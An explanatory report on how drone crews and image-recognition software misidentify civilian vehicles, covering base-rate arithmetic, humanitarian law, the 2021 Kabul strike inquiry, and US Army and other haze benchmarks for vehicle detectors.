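# Human-machine teaming against the misidentification of civilian vehicles in drone targeting

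## How drone crews and software identify vehicles

Much of a military drone crew's work is deciding what the drone's camera shows, including whether a shape on the road is a truck, what kind of truck it is, and who is using it. Crews sometimes get this wrong, as does the image-recognition software that some armed forces now run on drone video. Both do worse when fog, smoke, rain or distance hides the details that distinguish an army truck from a commercial one. If a crew mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one and fires, the people inside may die.

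One proposed safeguard is human-machine teaming, in which a person and a machine share a task, in this case identifying vehicles. Usually, the software labels the vehicle, a person reviews the label, and the crew or its commanders weigh both judgements before anyone decides to strike.

### From the camera to the decision

When a US drone observes a flatbed truck on a country road, the targeting process follows six steps set out in the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), its doctrine for joint targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The sequence covers targets that turn up during an operation and also serves as a last check on targets that planners chose earlier.

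Finding starts with detection, which means noticing that an object, such as a vehicle, is present in an image. The camera operator can do this by eye, or software can do it. Project Maven, a US programme that applies image recognition to surveillance footage, detects and tags objects so that human analysts can decide where to look first, according to the Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023). Tagging involves classification, which means assigning a detected object to a category, such as civilian truck or military truck. Where a crew has no such software, the camera operator or an analyst watching the same video classifies the object. In targeting doctrine, the vehicle is so far only an "emerging target", which the staff may still discard, put on a no-strike list or keep watching.

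In the fix step, the crew points its sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. None of the six steps is set aside for reviewing a machine's label, so a person has to do it here by comparing the label with the picture and whatever else is known about the truck. The step should end in positive identification, the military standard of reasonable certainty that a target is a lawful military one. Positive identification can come from visual recognition, electronic signals, or systems that tell friend from foe. "Reasonable certainty" is not defined as a percentage, which makes the standard hard to apply when software gives its confidence as one.

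The crew then tracks the truck. If they lose it behind a row of trees, they will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well, because the truck that comes out may be a different one.

The decision to strike comes in the doctrine's "target" step. Staff officers check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines rules of engagement as official directives on when, where, how and against whom military forces may use force. The staff also estimate the harm to anyone nearby and propose a weapon. Whoever holds the authority under the commander's guidance then approves or refuses the strike. In the "engage" step, the crew receives the order and fires, watching until the end for any change that should stop them. Afterwards they assess the damage.

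On paper, software, where it is used, detects and classifies vehicles, and people make the positive identification and the decision. In practice, these steps can run together. According to US Department of Defense doctrine, a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to carry out all of them, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Fewer people then have a chance to catch a wrong label.

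### What the software puts out

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture's pixels and outputs a number for each category. It learns from labeled examples rather than from hand-written rules such as "military trucks have canvas covers". Its developers collect thousands of pictures, and people label each one "civilian truck" or "military truck". A training program runs the pictures through the network, compares each output with the human label, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to bring the output closer to the label. After many rounds, the outputs match most of the labels.

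A network can label its training pictures correctly by relying on details that have nothing to do with the vehicles. If most of the military trucks in those pictures were on sand, sand will push the output towards "military". This is why developers test the network on pictures it wasn't trained on, and why a good test result from one landscape is weak evidence about another.

What comes out at the end is a score. With two categories, the network computes a raw number for each, call them *m* for military and *c* for civilian, and a standard formula turns these into shares that add up to 1:

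score for "military" = e^m / (e^m + e^c)

If *m* is 2.0 and *c* is 0.6, the score is 0.80. The network calculates this score by applying weights learned from other pictures to this one, so 0.80 doesn't guarantee an 80% chance that the truck is military. The shares also have to add up to 1, so a network with only these two categories will divide its score between them even if the picture shows a tractor or a grey smudge.

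A confidence score of 0.80 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the identifications it scores at 0.80 are correct. Developers can measure calibration on test pictures and can often improve it, but they have to measure it again when conditions change.

The crew may never see the software's score for a vehicle. Often the screen shows only a box around the vehicle and a word, because someone has set a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software labels it "military". Raising the threshold to 0.9 would keep some civilian vehicles from getting that label, but the software would also miss more military ones. The person who set the threshold decided which mistakes to accept, quite possibly long before the flight.

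### Two kinds of mistake, and the base rate

Labelling a civilian vehicle as military is a false positive, and labelling a military vehicle as civilian is a false negative. False positives are the greater danger to civilians on the road, while false negatives endanger the soldiers a missed vehicle is on its way to attack.

How often a "military" label is wrong depends on the software's accuracy and heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all vehicles in view that are military. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles pass under the drone, 50 of them military, and the software correctly labels 90% of the military vehicles and 90% of the civilian ones. It then labels 45 military vehicles and 95 civilian vehicles as "military", so about 68% of those labels are wrong.

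| | Flagged as military | Labelled civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All vehicles | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, but 95 of the 140 it flags as military are civilian, so 68% of its flags are wrong. This happens without any malfunction because 950 of the vehicles are civilian and only 50 are military. Wrongly flagging a tenth of the civilian vehicles produces 95 false flags, more than the 45 correct flags it gets from identifying nine tenths of the military ones.

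Written generally, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of military vehicles that the software flags and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb]

If software correctly flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones, 10% of its flags will be wrong on a road where half the vehicles are military. On a road where only 5% are military, about one flag in six will be wrong even if the software wrongly flags just 1% of civilian vehicles. A "90% accurate" rating is therefore of little use to a crew that doesn't know the mix of vehicles on the road.

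A well-calibrated score can also mislead when the base rate changes. Suppose a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance that a truck is military on a test set in which half the trucks are military. The odds there are 4 to 1 in favour of "military". On a road where one truck in twenty is military, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same picture with the same score gives odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%. This assumes that the trucks on the road look like those in the test set, which is optimistic. In a real operation nobody knows the base rate exactly, and a crew that has spent days looking for one convoy may well guess too high.

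### Why the type of vehicle does not settle the matter

Even if the software and the crew both identify a truck's type correctly, it could still be the wrong thing to attack, because armies use civilian trucks and civilians drive former military ones.

The legal test for a military objective comes from Article 52 of *Additional Protocol I*, the 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if its "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A vehicle's type is evidence mostly about its nature. A baker's van full of mortar shells can be a lawful target because of its use, while a retired army truck full of hay normally isn't one, even if a classifier correctly labels it a "military truck". Use tends to show in behaviour, such as where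 a vehicle stopped and what people loaded onto it, and a classifier working from single pictures has no information about that behaviour.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids fighters to feign civilian status to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but it allows camouflage and decoys, so drone crews should expect some military vehicles to be hard to recognise.

Four articles of the Protocol matter most to the crew and its commanders. Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 similarly requires the parties, in case of doubt, to presume that objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" are not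 in military use. It lists places of worship, houses and schools as examples but doesn't mention vehicles. The words "such as" leave the list open, though, and a family car fits the description more easily than an old army truck does.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. Queguiner notes in a review article for the Red Cross that these duties are limited to what is feasible. Presumably more is feasible for the crew of a drone that can circle for hours than for a soldier under fire. The duty to verify falls on people, so a classifier's label can help them meet it but cannot relieve them of it.

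The United States, which has signed but not ratified the Protocol, long disputed the rule about doubt. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, it held that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status, and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its Law of War Manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise, although a footnote immediately qualifies the presumption. In *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon's general counsel also pointed to a new section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, and insisted that the law lets commanders decide quickly on a good-faith reading of what they know.

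Neither the Protocol nor the quoted wording of the manual sets a numerical threshold for doubt. But on the road with 1,000 vehicles, a vehicle that has been flagged, with no other evidence, has a 68% chance of being civilian, and it is hard to argue that this doesn't count as doubt.

### In the loop, on the loop, in a team

Public debate about such systems mostly concerns the human's position relative to "the loop", the cycle from spotting a target to destroying it. A human in the loop makes the final decision to fire. A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but the system goes ahead by itself if nobody does. C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* draws the contrast in roughly these terms.

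The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that the same gun system for shooting down incoming rockets can count as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous, depending on the mode its operators select. An article in War on the Rocks argues for dropping terms like "human in the loop" because they falsely imply that a person is watching continuously, which even many conventional weapons don't allow. Before the Pentagon last rewrote its directive, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in US weapons policy either.

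"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe who has the power to fire or to stop the firing, while human-machine teaming concerns who contributes to the judgement about what a vehicle is. An officer who approves every flag without looking at the picture is in the loop but contributes nothing to the identification. An analyst and a classifier sorting last month's footage are a human-machine team even though no weapon is involved.

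Not everyone would call a drone crew and its software a team. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which both sides must share an understanding of the situation, communicate in both directions and hand tasks back and forth as things change. It considers almost the same case, a drone operator whose software recognises targets, and concludes that the software is a tool and that "team" is the wrong word. That objection has some merit, since a research review, *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023), found no consistent definition. But the broad sense is more useful for the people in a vehicle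 under surveillance, because their safety depends on a second judgement catching an error in the first, and a tool can supply that judgement as well as a teammate can.

Whether a person catches the software's error in identifying a vehicle depends on how they treat its label. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Rickli and colleagues say that people who trust a system too much give up their own control over the result. Under-reliance is giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy deserves, which they say wastes the benefit of having the system.

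On the road with 1,000 vehicles, a reviewer with strong automation bias approves all 140 flags, and 95 civilian vehicles go forward as military. A reviewer who ignores the software judges by eye alone. Telling reviewers to "trust the machine" or "be sceptical" won't fix this, because the weight a flag deserves depends on the base rate, the threshold, the visibility and how well the reviewer can judge that particular image. Berretta and colleagues cite four conditions from the US National Academies for a human-AI team to do better than either the person or the AI alone. The person must be able to anticipate how the system behaves, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions with its output, and control it. A crew that sees a box and the word "military", with no score and no record of the system's past mistakes, would struggle to meet even the first condition.

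## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021, misjudged by people alone

On 29 August 2021 a US strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it and killed ten civilians. People made the identification by eye and from intelligence reports. They were right about the type of vehicle throughout but wrong about who was driving and what he was carrying. The case is therefore a good test of how much wrongful targeting better vehicle recognition could prevent.

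### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

At the time of the strike, US forces were evacuating people through Kabul airport, where three days earlier an attack at one of the gates by ISIS-K, the Afghan affiliate of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. U.S. Central Command (2021), the headquarters in charge of US operations in Afghanistan, published a briefing in which its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, went through the day of the strike stop by stop. In the 36 hours beforehand, commanders at the airport and the strike cell (the team running the surveillance) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla.

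The cell had as many as six Reaper drones watching a compound that it linked to ISIS-K planners. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up there. Two men got out, took a bag from a third man and drove off, and the drones followed the car.

The car picked up another man with a bag at 9:05. At 9:35 it stopped at a compound that housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. The cell didn't know that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the organisation. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time the cell received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the men returned to the aid office and loaded the boot with what the cell took for explosives. Ahmadi was in fact carrying water containers, according to Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*.

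Ahmadi then dropped off his passengers one by one. At 4:51 p.m. he backed the car into the courtyard of a family home about three kilometres from the airport, closer than it had been all day. A man walked up to the car, and the cell took him for a co-conspirator.

General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the strike, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. McKenzie explained the timing by saying that the car could reach the airport within moments and that hitting it while it stood still would lower the risk to civilians. At 4:53 a single Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the car, killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest was two years old, according to a list from CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war.

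### The first account and its reversal

That day U.S. Central Command (2021) announced that it had eliminated "an imminent ISIS-K threat" and was confident it had hit the target. It cited large secondary explosions as a sign that the car had been full of explosives. A few days later General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called the strike "righteous", according to PBS's *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike*. As late as 13 September the Pentagon's spokesman maintained that the strike had prevented an attack.

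McKenzie withdrew the claim on 17 September. He called the strike a "tragic mistake" and said the car and the dead probably had no connection with ISIS-K. The fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car, although analysts couldn't rule out a small amount of explosive. In November, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the car, its contents and its driver had posed no risk to US forces.

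In January 2023, after a lawsuit by the New York Times, the Pentagon released 66 redacted pages of Central Command's inquiry. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of nine witnesses learned almost at once that the strike might have killed civilians, and that within three hours analysts believed three children were dead. That makes the first day's assurance that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties hard to defend. It doesn't mean that anyone yet knew the driver was innocent, and McKenzie may well be right that the military took longer to realize that.

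### What the cell missed and what it misread

Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page public summary of a classified report, found no violation of law. It attributed the error to "execution errors", communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

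Part of the failure was that people did not see something the camera had recorded. The cell counted two adult men at the house, one in the car and one beside it. When its members went back over the video, they found partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Said found evidence of a child two minutes before the missile hit but thought analysts could easily have missed it, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The footage the Pentagon later released shows a blurry figure in white next to a taller one in black, according to the Dallas Express. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that Said also thought a lack of high-resolution video played a part. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) gives a different explanation, that the children were outside the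 frame. Both accounts could be true if they describe different children or different moments.

Almost everything else was interpretation. The cell saw the event correctly and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

| What the cell saw | What it concluded | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspect compound | The Corolla from the intelligence reports | An aid worker's car |
| Men loading the boot | Men moving explosives | Men moving water containers |
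| A man walking up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | A civilian at a family home |
| A large fireball after the strike | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

Said saw no reason to doubt the intelligence itself. In remarks that Janes quotes, he said the breakdown was in the "correlation of that intelligence to a specific house" and to that car. A reporter asked McKenzie whether the drones had lost one Corolla and picked up another. In fact, the cell chose the wrong car at the start and never lost track of it.

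The odds arithmetic used earlier for trucks shows how a belief like this can grow over a day. Take an invented case in which a given white Corolla has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the bomber's, and the watchers make five observations, such as a bag changing hands. The rule is

final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

where each *r* is how many times likelier that observation is with a bomber at the wheel than with an ordinary driver. If ordinary drivers carry bags just as often, every *r* is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999. Watchers who expect a bomber might treat each observation as four times likelier from a bomber. They then multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and believe there is a 51% chance that they have found their man. Five more observations of the same sort would take them to 99.9%. The real starting odds were higher, since the car had stopped at a compound that McKenzie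 still connected with ISIS-K after the inquiry, but the mechanism is the same.

The length of the surveillance is therefore weak evidence of care. McKenzie insisted that it "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched for eight hours, but later in the same briefing he said that his forces lacked the time to study the target's habits properly. Said similarly acknowledged that he'd had weeks with data that the cell had to digest in hours. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look for signs that the car was harmless.

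Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, give an example of time used that way. A helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so it moved to look from another angle, saw that the two were children, and held its fire. The Kabul cell watched for eight more hours but apparently saw nothing it was willing to count as evidence against its theory.

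McKenzie also judged that the cell had reached "reasonable certainty", the standard that positive identification requires. He was probably right, because the standard describes how sure people are, and the cell's members were sure.

Said advised reporters not to generalise from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his own account raises questions about how the whole drone programme picks targets. The objection looks sound, because confirmation bias is not limited to the Kabul strike. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also finds it in the 2015 US strike on a hospital in Afghanistan.

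### What software could have changed

A vehicle classifier would have correctly labelled the Corolla "car", or perhaps "civilian car", but the cell would have learned nothing from this because it already expected a civilian car from the intelligence. Software that could recognise makes and colours might even have done harm, because the cell could have taken a correct match for a white Corolla as further confirmation.

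The case for software that watches for people is stronger. Lewis and Ilachinski propose using object recognition, of the kind developed for Project Maven, to scan the area around a target and alert the crew when someone new appears. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which makes it easier to miss a person walking into the area. Lewis and Ilachinski apply the idea to Kabul and suggest that an alert might trigger an automatic pause. According to McKenzie, the cell was convinced that the area was clear of civilians, but the strike killed ten people, seven of them children. An alert would have contradicted a belief on which the cell based its decision.

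Software that alerts crews to civilians might still have failed to prevent the strike. It would have had to pick out a small, blurry, partly hidden figure, and someone would have had to read the alert and stop the strike, all in about two minutes. No software can detect a child outside the frame. In a crowded city the alert would also go off constantly, and crews might learn to ignore it. Devitt (2022) warns that if engineers spend most of their effort on categorising military targets, the resulting system will be poor at noticing the people and objects it ought to protect.

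Even a perfect alert would not have corrected the main error, which was the cell's belief that Ahmadi was a bomber. The cell might have waited for the children to move away before striking.

### A reviewer who argues against the identification

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, but the public summary doesn't specify any. One possibility is a reviewer assigned to argue that the target is a civilian. The reviewer would get the same video and intelligence as the cell, look for an innocent explanation of each observation, and ask what an ordinary driver would have done differently.

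In Kabul, such a reviewer could have helped most by finding out who occupied the compound where the car stopped at 9:35, more than seven hours before the strike. The aid organisation there was registered with the US Agency for International Development, so another part of the US government already knew of it. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military counts visits to suspected enemy locations when it builds a case against someone, but has no equivalent process for finding places that suggest a person is harmless. Software could help by checking each stop against a list of aid offices, clinics and schools, provided somebody keeps the list up to date.

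A reviewer would have been less useful once the car was in the courtyard, with only two minutes to study the same blurry picture as everyone else. And if a car really is carrying a bomb, people at the airport could die during a long argument. A commander can easily ignore someone whose job is to object to every strike, so the rules would probably have to make the commander answer the objection before approving the strike. The proposal is plausible for errors of interpretation, but the Kabul inquiry did not test it.

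### Two thousand incidents of civilian harm

Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, the non-profit organisation that runs the Center for Naval Analyses. Its researchers have examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, mostly from US and coalition operations, reconstructing them from military records, investigations and outside reports.

CNA sorts the causes of civilian harm into misidentification, in which forces attack civilians they mistake for a military target, and collateral damage, in which forces attack the intended military target and hurt civilians nearby. It found that misidentification accounted for about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, where the military had assumed that nearly all the harm was collateral. That share may not hold for other wars. More precise weapons are only a partial answer because they don't prevent forces from misidentifying civilians.

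Misidentification can come from misperception, when civilians look or behave like a threat, or from misassociation, when forces attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong people. While an investigation was still open, Lewis and Ilachinski attributed the Kabul error to the car's appearance and behaviour. Given Said's finding about correlation, misassociation describes the error at least as well. Collateral damage includes harm to civilians whom planners missed or who arrived late, and harm from stray weapons and secondary explosions.

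In a later summary, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, the researchers divide the causes more finely into twelve "pathways to harm", and state that every incident involved at least one and that AI could at least partly mitigate all twelve. The count of pathways rests on real incidents. The claim about AI is a judgement by analysts who matched problems to technologies, and no trial stands behind it. Besides the alert for people entering the target area, they suggest software that would

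- compare recent images with those used to estimate civilian harm, and point out changes such as extra cars beside a building;
- warn that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one the crew started with;
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, which crews can miss on infrared video because it doesn't show colours properly.

The swap warning would not have gone off in Kabul, because the drones followed the same car all day. The symbol detector is the furthest developed, and the Australian armed forces have tested it in field experiments.

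Past experience is a reason to test all of these before relying on them. Forces in Afghanistan once stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians. CNA found that civilian harm then rose, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn a driver.

### US policy up to 2026

Early in 2022, RAND noted that the Pentagon had no organisation or staff dedicated to monitoring civilian harm and feeding the lessons back into planning. That August the department issued its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which, according to Crootof, included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk of civilian harm. A formal policy, new institutions and about 166 posts followed. The Pentagon also commissioned further research from CNA, including *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024).

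Most of this seems to be gone. Crootof, a law professor, reported in an April 2026 essay that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the Pentagon scrapped the policies, cut the posts and closed the institutions. The essay is an openly critical opinion piece, but these are factual claims. The Pentagon has kept using AI in war, including what it calls "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran.

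## The US Army smoke tests and what haze does to recognition

The watchers in Kabul had a clear enough picture to follow one white Corolla for eight hours. In fog, smoke or rain, a crew may not be able to tell what kind of vehicle it is watching, because the picture loses the details that distinguish one truck from another. A classifier doesn't restore those details. If the person and the software work from the same hazy video, they will probably tend to misidentify the same vehicles. These correlated errors make a second judgement less of a safeguard than it would be in clear air.

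*A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (Narayanan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Army used real smoke to study the machine side of this problem.

### How haze takes away contrast

Haze scatters away some of the light on its way from the truck to the camera. It also scatters daylight from elsewhere into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the picture. The standard model of both effects is

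I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records at one point in the picture, *J* is the brightness that point would have in clear air, and *A* is the brightness of the veil. The transmission *t* is the share of the truck's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance *d* and the scattering coefficient *β*, which is higher in thicker haze.

By a common convention, visibility is the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast survives. If visibility is 1 km, then e^(−1000β) = 0.02, so *β* is about 0.0039 per metre. Subtracting the equation for the road from the equation for the truck beside it cancels the veil and leaves the original difference in brightness multiplied by *t*. At 300 m, *t* is 0.31, so 31% of the contrast survives, and at 600 m about 10% does. A crew can therefore lose most of the contrast at distances well within the reported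 visibility.

An invented example in grey levels, of which an ordinary digital picture has 256, shows why small details go first.

| Difference in grey levels | Clear air | 300 m | 600 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck against road | 51 | 16 | 5 |
| Seam in a canvas cover against the canvas | 8 | 2 | Less than 1 |

At 600 m the truck is still faintly visible, but the seam's contrast is smaller than the smallest step the camera can record, so neither a person nor a program can reliably recover the seam from that frame.

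For a drone, *d* is the length of the line of sight that runs through haze. If the same haze lay in a layer 100 m deep, a camera looking straight down would keep 68% of the contrast. A camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizon would look through 200 m of haze and keep 46%. The steeper view is clearer but hides the sides of the truck.

### Smoke, rain and what other sensors recover

The worked example assumes that the haze is equally thick everywhere, which describes some fog fairly well but smoke poorly. Smoke drifts in clumps, so *t* can differ between the front and back of the same truck and change a second later. Narayanan and colleagues criticise artificial haze datasets for assuming uniform haze. A crew can sometimes wait for a gap in smoke, but waiting is little use in a fog bank.

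Rain has larger and sparser drops. They streak across the frame, blur it and collect on the lens, and the haze equation covers none of these effects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a test of road-vehicle cameras, the software still picked out the main types of vehicle in fog but found fewer vehicles in rain. It did worst at night, when it detected a nearby vehicle but missed the buses and pedestrians around it. Fog, rain and night might rank differently from the air, where the camera looks through more of the weather and the vehicles appear smaller.

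Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths nearly twenty times longer than those of visible light. Fine smoke particles scatter these longer waves much less. *Thermal Infrared Single Image Dehazing and Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2023) shows a scene in which smoke obscures much less of the thermal image than of the ordinary one. Heavy fog degrades both kinds of image because its droplets are larger.

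According to *EGM-Det* (2026), a paper on combining visible and thermal cameras on drones, visible images supply texture, colour and structure, while thermal images make warm objects stand out and depend less on lighting. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) similarly found that thermal images made people under trees conspicuous, while colour images preserved outlines and the surrounding scene. In haze, a thermal camera is thus better at restoring the ability to detect a vehicle than the ability to classify it. A hot engine is good evidence that someone has driven a truck recently, but not of who drove it.

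Radar also gets through most fog and ordinary smoke and can measure a vehicle's position and speed, but it doesn't show paint or markings. An enemy can block these sensors, though. The Army's smoke generators, for example, can spread graphite to block infrared and carbon fibre to block radar, as well as fog oil to block visible light. The cloud also hides civilian vehicles on the same road.

### The Army's measured smoke

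The Army used only fog oil for the 2022 benchmark. Its test range had six generators for covering large areas with smoke, and laser instruments measured how much light got through. The readings ranged from 100% to below 1%. At 1%, the smoke blocked as much light as about 1.2 km of the haze in the example above.

A drone flew back and forth over the field at heights of 15 to 50 m, carrying a visible-light camera and a thermal one. A small wheeled robot drove through the smoke with a camera 60 cm off the ground. The team also recorded both views without smoke to pair each hazy picture with a similar clear one. The published analysis uses only the colour images.

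The targets included sedans, vans, pickup trucks, small utility vehicles, mannequins, barrels, barriers and red backpacks. None of the ten categories was a military truck. The benchmark therefore measures whether software can find vehicles in smoke, but it can't measure how often it would mistake a civilian van for a military one.

The team tested four widely used detectors, programs that draw a box around each object and attach a score, and reported their average precision. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half the area the two cover together. Average precision is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged as the score threshold falls and the detector goes from finding few vehicles to finding all of them. A perfect detector gets 100.

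| Detector | Drone, smoke | Drone, after dehazing | Robot, smoke | Robot, after dehazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 69.3 | 77.8 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 68.7 |
| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| YOLOX | 49.9 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 44.1 |

Dehazing means running a program meant to remove haze from the picture before the detector processes it. The table uses the team's own method, Cycle-DehazeNet, which raised all eight scores. Another method, FFA-Net, changed the drone scores by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, so it was practically useless. Methods designed for patchy haze generally did better than those designed for uniform haze. Training the detectors to cope with changes in altitude also helped, but only by about two points.

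Narayanan and colleagues concluded that the detectors performed poorly, but their results don't show how much of that was due to the smoke. The annotators marked every box as in light, medium or heavy haze, and lasers measured the smoke, but the team didn't publish the detectors' scores by haze level or on the clear pictures. These omissions are strange because measured smoke was the main thing this dataset had that others lacked.

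The evidence is also weak in other ways. The drone test set has 119 images, all with grass or concrete in the background. According to UG2 Challenge's *A2I2 Haze Dataset*, the page for a public competition that used the images, the competition's 177 training pairs came from 12 videos. Frames from one video resemble each other, so these pairs provide much less information than 177 separate scenes would. The team also acknowledges that two lasers can't measure a patchy cloud everywhere.

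In the tests, YOLOX kept misidentifying small black-and-white boards, placed there to measure the smoke, as vehicles, even in dehazed pictures. Human reviewers are well placed to catch this sort of error, since anyone who knew about the boards would have dismissed those detections at once. But the people labelling the robot's pictures also had trouble finding the edges of objects in the smoke. The team had to work out the bounding boxes from the known positions of the robot and the targets, then correct them by hand. A drone crew over a real road doesn't have known target positions to check against.

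### Later tests, in real fog

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *HazyDet*, with about 383,000 labelled vehicles in 11,600 drone images. They consider the Army set too small and too dependent on artificial smoke. They created most of their own haze artificially, by applying the haze equation to clear pictures, but they also photographed 600 scenes in real fog.

They ran 19 existing detectors and one of their own. Theirs came first, with a mean average precision across cars, trucks and buses of 52.0 in synthetic haze and 38.7 in real fog. In real fog, its average precision was 55.0 on cars, 39.2 on buses and 21.9 on trucks. All 20 detectors did worst on trucks.

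The detectors probably handled trucks much worse than buses because buses look alike, whereas "truck" covers tankers, flatbeds, tippers and box vans. The rarity of trucks in the training pictures, which contain about 21 cars for every truck, may also contribute, but buses are slightly rarer. The variety among trucks would also make it harder to divide them into civilian and military ones. The real-fog test has only 142 trucks, so the exact score deserves little weight.

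Dehazing also looked less promising in this test. Feng and colleagues took a detector trained on clear pictures and tried nine methods of dehazing the images before it processed them. In real fog, three methods lowered its score, five raised it by less than a point, and the best raised it from 21.5 to 24.2. The same type of detector trained on hazy pictures scored 33.4 without dehazing. The Army's gains may have been bigger because it dehazed the training pictures as well as the test pictures, so the detectors learned from images like those they would face.

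The haze equation itself shows why cleaning up a picture has limits. Solving it for the clear brightness gives

J = [I − A(1 − t)] / t

Dividing by *t* restores the contrast, but it also enlarges every error in the recorded brightness. At 600 m in the earlier example, *t* is about 0.1, so camera noise grows tenfold along with the truck's contrast. Neural networks can produce a smoother picture by filling in what trucks usually look like. This is dangerous for targeting because a reviewer who sees a crisp canvas cover in the dehazed image cannot tell whether it was on the truck or came from the training pictures. Showing the original image alongside would be safer.

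Training for haze has produced better results. In *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), a detector trained without adaptation to haze scored 34.6 on the HazyDet synthetic test. An adapted version, trained partly on its own more reliable predictions for hazy images, scored 66.9. Its truck score rose from 13.6 to 44.9, but trucks were still the lowest-scoring category by more than 30 points. Training for fog may reduce accuracy in good weather, a trade-off that *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines for cameras that detect drones.

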